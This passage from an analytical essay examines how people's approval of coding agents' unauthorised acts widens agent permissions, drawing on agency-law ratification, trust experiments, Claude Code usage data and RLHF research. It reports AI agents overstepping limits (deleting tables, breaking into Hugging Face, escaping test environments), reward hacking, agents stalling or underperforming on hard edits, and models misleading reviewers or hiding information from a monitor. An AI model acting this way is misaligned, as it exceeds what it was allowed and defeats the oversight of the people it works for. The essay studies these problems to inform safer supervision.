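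The principal must know the material facts, and whoever claims ratification usually has to prove this knowledge. But if the principal knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, and approved the act without doing so, a court may find that they accepted the risk of being wrong. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a company whose agent sent an unlawful text-message advertisement. The company had not ratified the message, because it neither knew of the violation nor had information that should have made it investigate.

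By this standard, an engineer who accepts a passing test without knowing that the agent had deleted a table has not ratified the deletion. The engineer might have ratified it if the agent's summary mentioned "database cleanup" and the engineer didn't ask what that meant.

Material facts don't necessarily include whether the act was a good idea. Kleinberger imagines an agent who, without authority, contracts to sell frozen orange juice. The principal affirms the contract, and neither knows that pests have wiped out a major source of supply, which makes it a very bad deal. Under the previous Restatement, the principal is still bound, because the missing information concerned only the value of the deal. The current Restatement is less clear. Under either version, a principal could know exactly what an agent had agreed to, and so be able to ratify it, without knowing how carefully the agent had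 decided.

The principal must accept the whole transaction or none of it. If someone sells your car without permission and includes a 90-day warranty, you can't keep the sale and drop the warranty. If you ratify the sale, you also take on liability for any false statements they made to get the buyer to agree. This rule protects the buyer, who agreed to the sale with the warranty. When a coding agent fixes a test and deletes a table, no third party has agreed to both changes, so the engineer can keep the fix and restore the table.

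Ratification can also come too late. If an agent without authority contracts to sell a house and the house burns down the next day, the owner can't then ratify the sale and make the buyer pay. In the United States, the third party can withdraw before the principal ratifies, though English law doesn't allow this. In Germany, the third party can ask the principal to say whether they will ratify, and two weeks of silence counts as a refusal.

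A valid ratification takes effect from the date of the original act, but it can't change what the agent knew on that date. Ralph bought the BMW knowing that Sally had ruled out foreign cars, so he disobeyed her even though her ratification makes the purchase binding.

### An option exercised with hindsight

DeMott, who led the drafting of the current Restatement, compares the right to ratify to an option. The principal can wait to see how the market moves, then ratify the deal only if it has become attractive.

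Suppose an agent without authority agrees to buy goods for $10,000. By the time the principal finds out, the goods have a 20% chance of being worth $12,000 and an 80% chance of being worth $8,000. The purchase loses $1,200 on average. But if the principal can refuse at no cost, they will ratify only when the goods have risen in value, for an average gain of 0.2 × $2,000 = $400. If the agent makes 100 such purchases, the principal will ratify about 20, all of them profitable. Someone who later looked only at the ratified purchases would overestimate the agent's judgment.

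A principal can therefore ratify a profitable act without judging that the agent decided well. Sally can be pleased with the BMW and still think that Ralph should have called her first. The price can reasonably sway her when she is deciding whether she wants the car, but she would be showing outcome bias if she concluded from it that Ralph had been right to ignore her instruction.

DeMott mainly worries that the option is unfair to the third party, who may turn down other offers while the principal waits. The deadlines and the right to withdraw reduce the principal's advantage.

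A principal who ratifies an act usually also gives up any claim against the agent over it. In *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (1972), a jury had awarded a woman $30,000 in damages against a man over forgeries connected with a loan. The California Supreme Court ruled that he owed her no damages because she had ratified the forgeries.

An exception applies when a principal ratifies to avoid a loss. DeMott cites an illustration from the Restatement, based on a 1907 case, in which an agent lends the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal ratifies the loan by filing a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what they can, but the agent remains liable for having made it. French and Belgian law go further and let a principal ratify an act while expressly reserving any claims against the agent.

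An engineer could easily be in the same position as that lender. If the deleted table mattered and has no backup, the easiest repair may be to rewrite the billing job to work without it. The project's history would then show the engineer accepting the deletion and building on it, although they did so only to limit the damage.

### The stolen settlement

A dispute over a car accident in Colorado centred on how much a principal has to understand to ratify an act. George Siener's lawyer sued the other driver, Kalman Zeff, then settled with Zeff's insurer for $25,000 without telling Siener. The lawyer cashed the cheque and ran off with the money. Siener, who no longer had a lawyer, applied to a state fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and it paid him $25,000. About a year later he hired a new lawyer and revived his lawsuit. The trial judge dismissed it, partly on the ground that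 Siener had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money.

The Colorado Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *George J. Siener v. Joyce Zeff* (2008). It found the evidence too unclear to decide, without further inquiry, whether Siener had rejected the settlement. Siener had told the fund that he never agreed to settle for $25,000 and that he expected more surgery. But he had also kept the fund's payment, acknowledged it as full reimbursement, and referred to the money his lawyer stole as his portion of the settlement.

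Zeff's side argued that Siener had ratified the settlement by keeping the benefit, by basing a claim on the settlement, and by failing to repudiate it. The judges held that each of these grounds depended on what Siener had understood. Nothing in the fund's rules or in the form he signed indicated that taking its money would ratify the settlement, and nothing in the record showed that he knew he could repudiate it. This standard is stricter than the previous Restatement's, under which a principal could ratify an act without knowing the legal effect of doing so.

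The court also made sure that Siener couldn't keep the settlement money while continuing to sue. If the trial judge found that he had not ratified the settlement, he could continue the lawsuit only after putting the $25,000 in escrow, where neither side could use it until the case ended.

If an engineer had clicked "accept" on a contractor's work, a court like Colorado's would ask whether the engineer knew about the deletion and understood what the click would approve.

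### From one act to the next

Ratifying one act does not in itself authorise the agent to do it again. DeMott explains that consent to a past act is ineffective if it is open-ended or doesn't specify what the agent did. According to a note in the North Carolina Pattern Jury Instructions' *Agency* (2019), ratifying one act also doesn't require ratifying another that is entirely different.

Under the first Restatement, a principal's acquiescence in a single act clearly outside the agent's authority indicates affirmance of that act, while acquiescence in a series of acts indicates permission to do similar things in future. The Arkansas Supreme Court accepted this principle in *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company* (1937), a dispute over a man who was said to have issued temporary insurance cover for ten years with his superiors' knowledge. *Fort Dodge Creamery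 v. Com. State Bank*, a 1987 Iowa decision, repeats the rule. According to *Kansas Educational Ass'n, Etc. v. McMahan*, acquiescence over a period of time may be the best indirect proof of actual authority.

Accepting an agent's acts a few times may not be enough to establish the agent's authority. In *Brientnall v. Peters* (1934), a woman admitted that "in some cases" she had accepted loan repayments collected by a man who made mortgage loans for her. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court thought this was too little to show that he had authority to collect them.

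The current Restatement applies the idea to both actual and apparent authority. Under comment e to section 2.02, whether the principal knew of similar acts and acquiesced in them helps show whether the agent reasonably believed the principal would welcome another. Under comment b to section 3.03, a principal's inaction creates apparent authority if it gives a third party reason to believe that the principal is deliberately allowing the agent's conduct.

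Suppose the coding agent is a human contractor. She fixes the test, deletes a table that looks unused and tells the engineer, who decides to leave it deleted. The engineer has accepted that deletion, but the contractor can't rely on that acceptance alone to justify deleting another table the following week, because the engineer may simply have thought the first table wasn't worth restoring.

Suppose she reports a similar deletion every week for three months, and the engineer reads each report without objecting. By then she could reasonably believe that the engineer wants unused tables removed, so she probably has actual authority to remove the next one. She would not have it if the engineer had told her to ask first. She also couldn't rely on the engineer's silence if she had never reported the deletions, because the engineer can't acquiesce in something they don't know about. An engineer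 who accepts a hundred finished tasks without opening the log may therefore have permitted less than one who reads every report without objecting.

Apparent authority requires a third party who deals with the agent. Suppose a hosting company deletes tables at the contractor's request and notifies the engineer each time. After a dozen notices without a complaint, the company could reasonably assume that the engineer approves. If the engineer then privately tells the contractor to stop, the contractor loses her actual authority as soon as she has notice. But the hosting company hasn't been told, so the engineer may still be responsible if the company carries out the contractor's next request.

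Authority can therefore grow through silence, but withdrawing it usually takes a clear message. Actual authority also ends, however, when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer consent. If one of the deletions stopped the company's billing, the contractor should probably understand, without being told, that she must not delete another table on the same evidence.

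The word "similar" also limits what past tolerance authorizes. A dozen tolerated deletions of test data wouldn't entitle the contractor to delete customer records. The limit is weaker if she moves from test data to old logs and then to archived records, because each step resembles the one before. A court would still ask whether she could reasonably believe the engineer wanted that particular deletion.

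These rules support the third premise only in part. One approval isn't enough to widen an agent's authority, but repeatedly and knowingly tolerating an act can be. This is partly because tolerance is often good evidence of what a principal wants, which fits the view that agents gain freedom by earning trust. But the engineer's reason for staying silent may not matter. An engineer who lets deletions pass because nothing has broken may give the contractor as much authority as one who has checked each deletion and found it sound.

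Court cases can't show how often principals ratify unauthorised acts, because acts that pleased everyone seldom come before a judge. According to DeMott, the party invoking ratification in the United States is almost always a third party, often seeking to hold a principal liable for an agent's wrongdoing. The doctrine is better evidence of which safeguards judges and drafters thought necessary, such as knowledge of the facts and consent to a specific act. It doesn't show whether principals usually read the details before approving.

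### When the agent is software

A coding agent is not a legal agent, which the Restatement defines as a person who agrees to act for someone else. Kleinberger states that a computer program cannot be a legal agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. Desai and Riedl add that software can't consent to the relationship, and that the threat of liability won't discipline it as it might a human. So an engineer who accepts a coding agent's work is not strictly ratifying an agent's act, and the rules on acquiescence apply only by analogy.

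The user can still be bound by what the software does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The act calls such programs "electronic agents", a label that Kleinberger considers a contradiction in terms. If a shopping agent orders the wrong record player, its user may therefore owe the money without having approved the purchase, and there may be nothing left to ratify.

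When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024. Desai and Riedl warn that the more that people treat software as an independent agent, the more often companies will use this argument to limit their liability.

They also cite a preliminary injunction that a US court issued in March 2026 against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser could shop on Amazon for its users. That dispute was over access to Amazon's site. A user can approve a purchase but can't give the software Amazon's permission to use the site. Neither case depended on whether someone had ratified what the software did.

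Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, sees more value in the comparison with human agents. Kolt describes authority as something principal and agent work out through continuing interpretation, and expects a similar process with AI agents. If so, what a user has tolerated before would be an obvious clue to what they want now. But Kolt also notes that it may be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether an AI agent has worked effectively and ethically. A human agent has a duty to tell the principal material facts. It is unclear how anyone would establish what an AI agent knows or should know, so a user who relies on its reports may be tolerating acts they haven't heard about.

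Desai and Riedl explain that principals can't keep an agent's good deals and disown the bad ones, because then nobody could rely on the agent's word. They mention an entrepreneur who used AI tools to run customer service, and the software sometimes quoted the wrong prices. He honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent further mistakes, so he accepted the consequences of each error without giving the software permission to repeat it.

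Customers like his have a claim to fair treatment because they relied on information the software gave them, but the software has no such claim. An engineer who has let a coding agent delete twelve tables can require it to ask before deleting a thirteenth without being unfair to anyone, if the tool's permission settings allow it.

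## How approvals turn into standing permissions, and whether they are withdrawn

In agency law, a single approval isn't enough to widen an agent's authority, but a user can widen a coding agent's permissions with one click. The third premise is that approving one action leads people to allow more, and the fourth is that bad results don't lead them to withdraw as much permission. Experiments support the third premise, but they also suggest that people readily withdraw trust when they see something go wrong.

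### Trust after a lucky draw

Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment measured how chance results affect people's willingness to let someone else decide for them. Each of 111 students in Baron's decision-making class imagined being paired with a classmate whose choices would determine what both of them won. The students said whether they would let the classmate make two more choices if the experimenter paid them $5 to agree, then $3, and so on down to having to pay $5 themselves. Baron and Hershey counted the yes answers the students gave before and after learning how the classmate's first two choices had turned out.

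Each choice was between two decks of cards, and a red card won both players $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, while the mix in the other was unknown. The classmate drew from each deck once and either won both times or lost both times.

| Classmate's result | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won both times | 18 | 1 | 37 |
| Lost both times | 5 | 20 | 30 |

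In one version, students reacted this way even though the losing classmate had chosen better than the winning one. The classmate drew from the unknown deck first, so the colour of the card was a clue to what else was in it. It made sense to stay with that deck after a red card and to switch after a black one, but the classmate always switched. Of the students, 13 became more willing to trust the winner and 1 became less willing, while 3 became more willing to trust the loser and 12 became less willing.

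Almost all the students rated the classmate an average decision-maker, and only 23 gave any other answer. If everyone answered, at least 21 of the 44 people whose willingness changed must have rated the classmate average. People can therefore give someone more freedom after a good result without thinking better of that person's judgment.

This supports the third premise but counts against the fourth. About 32% of students became more willing after wins, and 36% became less willing after losses, so bad luck reduced trust about as often as good luck increased it. However, the table doesn't show how much each student's willingness changed, and the choices were hypothetical.

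Good results are so much more common than bad ones that an agent's authority would grow even if people responded equally strongly to both. The experiment can't show whether one bad result would undo the effect of many good ones, because each student learned of only two results, either both good or both bad.

### When people see an algorithm make mistakes

People may react more strongly to a machine's mistakes than to a classmate's bad luck. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast how well business students would do, or how many airline passengers each US state would have. Some first saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts were. Participants then chose whether a human's forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

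The model was better in all five studies, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. In the first study, which had 361 participants, those who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts had no clear effect on people's confidence in themselves. Across the studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Because similar earlier studies had produced weaker results, the researchers repeated the airline experiment with 1,036 people and found the effect again.

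If people treated coding agents this way, they would take away much of an agent's freedom after a few visible mistakes, and the fourth premise would be wrong. But the participants saw each forecast beside the true answer, so the errors were easy to notice. An agent that deletes an unused table on a guess has also made a mistake, but its user sees only a passing test. Rejecting the model also created no extra work in the first study, because everyone had to make their own forecasts anyway, whereas an engineer who stops using an agent has to do its work.

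*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites a later finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people can overcome this aversion if they can modify the algorithm's advice. Users of coding agents can do this by editing the result or redirecting the agent halfway through.

Other experiments have not found the effect. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (2023), participants chose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm, and did not lose confidence in the algorithm any faster after seeing it err. They cared about returns, but were slower to move to the algorithm because they had difficulty telling skill from luck. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions.

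Reviews suggest that aversion to AI is modest and depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined two decades of experiments, covering 76,142 participants, and found a small average aversion (*d* = −0.21) that varied with the context and changed over time. MIT Sloan describes another analysis of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment. Fixing a failing test fits those conditions fairly well. Both analyses cover attitudes to AI in general, so they can't show how much trust people withdraw after a particular failure.

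People's reactions may also depend on what they consider normal. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 people about a college where either admissions officers or an algorithm had screened applicants for ten years. In a test, an officer or an algorithm then missed 16 of 30 applicants who would fail to graduate. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was from 1 to 6.

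When officers were the norm, people rated the algorithm's errors 5.01 and an officer's 4.23. When the algorithm was the norm, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank mainly because people judged the officer more harshly, since they were barely more forgiving of the algorithm. The norm had a stronger effect on which of the two people recommended for the future, and when the algorithm was the norm, they showed a bias against the officer who had erred. If the same applies to agents, people who have come to see autonomous work as normal may keep allowing it after a failure they still consider serious.

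### How software stores an approval

Standing permissions are common. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow the agent to run anything in a programming language such as Python, but it isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who have written a rule. The share of all users with such a broad rule is nearly half in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

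An agent allowed to run any Python program can do almost anything, including delete a database table, because it can write the program itself. An engineer tired of approving the same test script might add a rule allowing this without thinking about databases. Courts ask whether a new act resembles those a principal has tolerated, but the software checks only whether the command matches the rule.

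Some users turn off permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

Anthropic's figures support only part of the third premise. They show that people often turn permission for one action into permission for many, and that the new permission can be much wider than the action that prompted it. But the "don't ask again" button appears before the agent acts, so a user who clicks it is extending prior approval. Good results from earlier runs may have encouraged that user, but the figures don't show whether they did.

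A company can also widen permissions for people who have made no such choice. From August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users who had set their own default kept it. Anthropic justified the change with its tests of the auto mode classifier, so the change did not depend on any user's judgment of a past action.

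The change loosened control for people who used to approve every command and now let most of them through. It tightened control for people who had allowed every Python program, because auto mode sets aside rules that broad and sends the commands to the classifier. Auto mode doesn't delete those rules, though, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### What experienced users allow

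Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people who had completed around 10 sessions.

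Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The pattern is good evidence that experienced users don't simply stop paying attention.

The rise in interruptions could come from more sessions running without approval of each action, even if no one is watching more closely. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, moving from 20% to 40% of sessions without approval would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. Each user would be as watchful as before in either mode, and interruptions would have replaced some of the approvals.

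People also interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with overreach. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had already received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some corrections may have been about actions the user hadn't wanted, but an interruption stops only the current turn and doesn't change the agent's permissions.

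Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical in a long task, so people may supervise least where mistakes are hardest to spot. However, a model estimated these figures, and it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

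### Why permissions grow

The case for earned trust rests partly on data from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic argues that users in general give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. It also found that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. Letting an agent make a few mistakes can be sensible if most are easy to undo.

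But a session can count as a success even if the agent overreached, and Anthropic doesn't report the independent error rate that would help distinguish earned trust from drift.

Better models probably explain some of the growth. The users the study compares by experience all joined after September 19, 2025, so their later sessions took place when newer models were available. However, the longest turns grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, without jumping when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability wasn't the only cause. But people might take weeks to notice that a model has improved, which would smooth out any jump.

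A change in which users remain could produce the same pattern. Someone who joined after September 19 needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published the study, so the most experienced users were unusually heavy ones. Imagine 100 new users, of whom 75 are cautious and skip approvals in 10% of sessions, while 25 are bold and skip them in half. Together they skip approvals in 20% of sessions. If all the bold users but only eight of the cautious ones reach 750 sessions, the rate among those who get there is about 40%, even though nobody has changed their habits. Losing that many cautious users may be unrealistic, but smaller losses could still explain part of the rise, and following the same people over time would show how much.

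Some new users may also have wanted more autonomy from the start but taken a while to change the default, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Convenience is another reason for standing permissions. In an interview for *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, said, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time". Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a tool that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. Nuro's engineers hated the approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip permissions entirely.

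People would tend to grant wider permissions for convenience even if good results had no effect on their judgment. The very broad Python rules fit this explanation well, since they save a lot of clicking but don't match any specific task the agent has shown it can do safely. If people were acting on earned trust, they would be more likely to write narrow rules for the tasks an agent has handled well.

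Drift caused by good results may well add to this, because people are more likely to take a shortcut if nothing has gone wrong. The practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they step back after a run of reliable work may be drifting in this way, but neither that survey nor Anthropic's data can separate the two causes. The evidence that permissions are widening is therefore much better than the evidence that biased approval is widening them.

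### Taking permissions back

Some users narrow an agent's permissions for certain actions. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's work, so he can check each review before it goes out. His colleagues at Nuro block especially dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Vorwerck also describes a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people, and an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure.

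These people restricted the agent because of what could go wrong, and Vorwerck's article doesn't describe any of them as reacting to a failure. The argument about drift suggests that people lack this kind of judgment. But the article appears on Anthropic's site and promotes auto mode, so its examples are unlikely to be typical.

If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the program automatically returns to manual approval, even if no harm has occurred. Anthropic also tightened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it in tests, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

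Little is known about how often ordinary users remove a permission after a bad result. Anthropic's June figures cover how many people had written a rule, but not how many had deleted one. The share of people with a rule is growing, which suggests that more people are adding their first rule than removing their last, though the share also depends on who joins and leaves. A rule can easily stay in place after it has stopped being useful, because it removes the prompt that might have led the user to reconsider it.

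Permissions may also become harder to withdraw the longer someone relies on an agent. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, that the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose the skills they would need to take over. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to AI agents and cite studies linking heavy use of AI to weaker skills. An engineer who hasn't written a database migration for a year may keep letting the agent do it even after it makes a mistake, because writing one by hand has become slower and riskier. The studies don't measure whether people leave an agent's permissions in place because their own skills have weakened.

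### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their abilities. After this visible harm, OpenAI narrowed its agents' authority. According to Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, it paused some of its most advanced work with models that could run code or reach the internet. It then introduced stricter isolation, continuous security testing and a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

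OpenAI also slowed its testing and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. In early August it paused internal work on a model called Astra until it could meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out further steps on security, monitoring and alignment.

None of this fits a simple version of the fourth premise, in which authority never shrinks. But the timing fits the worry about harmless overreach, because the large restrictions came only after the agents had affected another company. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

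Some of those restrictions were meant to be temporary. Maundrill describes the slower testing that way, and the pause on Astra was to last only until its workloads met the new standard. Lifting a pause doesn't necessarily restore the old risk, because an agent with the same freedom may do less damage in a better-isolated environment. One company's response to a widely publicised break-in is a poor guide to how an engineer responds to losing an afternoon's work.

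### A ratchet or a cycle

Under the four premises, authority works like a ratchet, widening more readily than it narrows. In a cycle, by contrast, authority widens gradually during quiet periods and shrinks sharply after visible harm. OpenAI's response looks more like part of a cycle, as does the behaviour of people who abandoned a forecasting model after seeing it err.

The difference depends on how large the cuts are. Suppose each action that does no visible harm widens an agent's authority by an amount *w*, and each visible harm cuts that authority, *A*, to a fraction *k* of its current level. If a share *p* of actions does visible harm, authority stops growing on average when

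*w*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *k*)*A*.

Authority can grow without limit if each harm removes only a small, fixed amount of it, but if each harm cuts it in half, it eventually settles around a stable level because the losses get larger as authority grows.

That level may still be far too high, because it depends on how often the agent does visible harm rather than how often it oversteps. Suppose two agents each overstep in 5% of their actions. The first does visible harm in one in five of those cases, or 1% of all its actions, and the second in one in fifty, or 0.1%. If *w* is one unit and each visible harm halves authority, the first agent's authority settles around 198 units and the second's around 1,998. The second agent ends up with about ten times as much authority because its mistakes are harder to see, even though it oversteps just as often.

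This model leaves out a lot, including that wider permissions can make harm more likely, which would bring the next cut sooner. Users may also cut permissions too far after a frightening failure and go back to approving hundreds of routine commands, which wastes their time and brings back approval fatigue.

To tell the two patterns apart, researchers would need to compare how much authority an agent had before each incident with how reliable it was at the time. If the agent has more authority before each incident than it had before the previous one, and its reliability has not increased to match, there is still a ratchet, even if authority drops sharply after each incident. A single incident at OpenAI can't establish this. Companies that make coding agents are better placed to find out, because they could record when users remove a permission, what happened just before, and how long users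 take to grant it again.

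## What happens when approvals also shape the agent's behaviour

The third premise can hold even if the engineer never changes a permission, because an approval can also make the agent overstep more often. This can happen if a developer trains the agent on users' approvals, if the agent keeps a memory of them, or if other agents see the approved work.

### Training on users' verdicts

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This training favours whatever the raters tend to approve, including what they approve by mistake.

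Some developers use customers' reactions in place of paid raters. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards. Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. It measures progress partly by how often the agent's edits stay in the codebase and how often users send a dissatisfied reply.

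Suppose a developer trains the engineer's agent this way. The engineer accepts the fix, so the whole run earns a reward, including the deletion. The approval doesn't discourage deletions, but it alone wouldn't make them more common. Training strengthens an action if runs that contain it earn more than runs that don't, and a deletion that nobody notices doesn't change the score.

The danger comes when overreach helps to win approval. Suppose that deleting a table is sometimes the easiest way to make a test pass. Users accept 85% of runs in which the agent leaves tables alone. When the agent deletes a table, the deletion visibly breaks something 2% of the time, and users always reject those runs. They accept 95% of the other runs with a deletion, so the overall approval rate with a deletion is 0.98 × 95%, or about 93%, and training favours deleting. But users wouldn't have to be very vigilant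 to reverse this. If they also rejected one in ten of the deletions they now accept, the rate would fall to about 84%, and training would favour leaving tables alone.

Training can also push an agent towards too much caution, as happened with Cursor's Composer. At one point the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. It also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because Cursor was leaving runs with broken commands out of the training data. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer didn't intend.

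Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, which is plausible for faults that users notice. They also expect agents to work longer before anyone responds, so users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit, and they consider this a clearer signal. It may well be a better signal of whether the task succeeded, but a worse one of whether the agent overstepped along the way.

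### Learning to convince the reviewer

An agent trained on approval might also learn to look right without getting better at its work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this effect in two tasks. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Once the model was trained, reviewers approved its work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. They also accepted wrong answers about 24 points more often and wrong programs 18 points more often. Some of the wrong programs were harder to read and passed every test the reviewers thought to run.

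These figures now look unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the software had cut the passages so short that at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that scored the answers wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being true. The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, though their paper doesn't mention this.

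When Chandna and colleagues used full passages and a newer model and made some smaller fixes, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human reviewers. They still accept that training on people's approval can create a reason to mislead those people.

Some reviews of agents have the same fault. An engineer who reads only the closing summary is in the same position as the scoring model that was not given the passage. The harm isn't inevitable, though. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall.

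### Rewarding the decision

Developers could instead reward an action for how sound it looks before anyone knows the result. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it. At step *t*, training tries to maximise

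*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the agent deletes a table at step 3 and the test passes at step 20, the deletion gets some of the credit. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises

*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer scores the deletion on what the agent had checked by step 3, and the test result can't change that score. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

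In the first of three experiments, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which the researchers scored on those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough ones. Both methods used the same ratings, and neither had a way to detect the trick. MONA worked because the model was no longer rewarded for writing weak tests when its program later passed them.

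In the second experiment, the model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from each summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone. When a Welsh and an English applicant had identical finances, it described the Welsh applicant's favourably and dwelt on how little money the English applicant had left over. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality. In the third experiment, in a simple simulated grid, the ordinarily trained agent blocked a camera so that it could score twice, and the MONA agent did not.

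One variation on the loan experiment is the most relevant to after-the-fact approval. The researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result, by having a copy of the model that was no longer learning make the decision. Although the rest of the method was unchanged, the agent soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. A reviewer who approves each of an agent's steps because the task succeeded is basing approval on those consequences.

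An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. MONA also requires someone to judge each step, which takes more work than checking a result.

MONA also doesn't help if the overseer misjudges a single action. An overseer who believes that any table with a name ending in "old" is safe to delete will reward the agent for deleting one, with or without MONA. The experiments were also artificial. In the programming experiment, for instance, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025 and did not recommend MONA for them.

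### Letting raters see the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the reverse in *RLHS*. A person who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out, and the AI can influence the guess. For example, a shopping assistant can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution, because the customer won't find out until after buying it. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model simulates what the customer does and what comes of it, and then the rater gives a score.

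The researchers trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model played the customer during training, but 200 people tested the finished assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
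| Regret rate among buyers | 64% | 23% |

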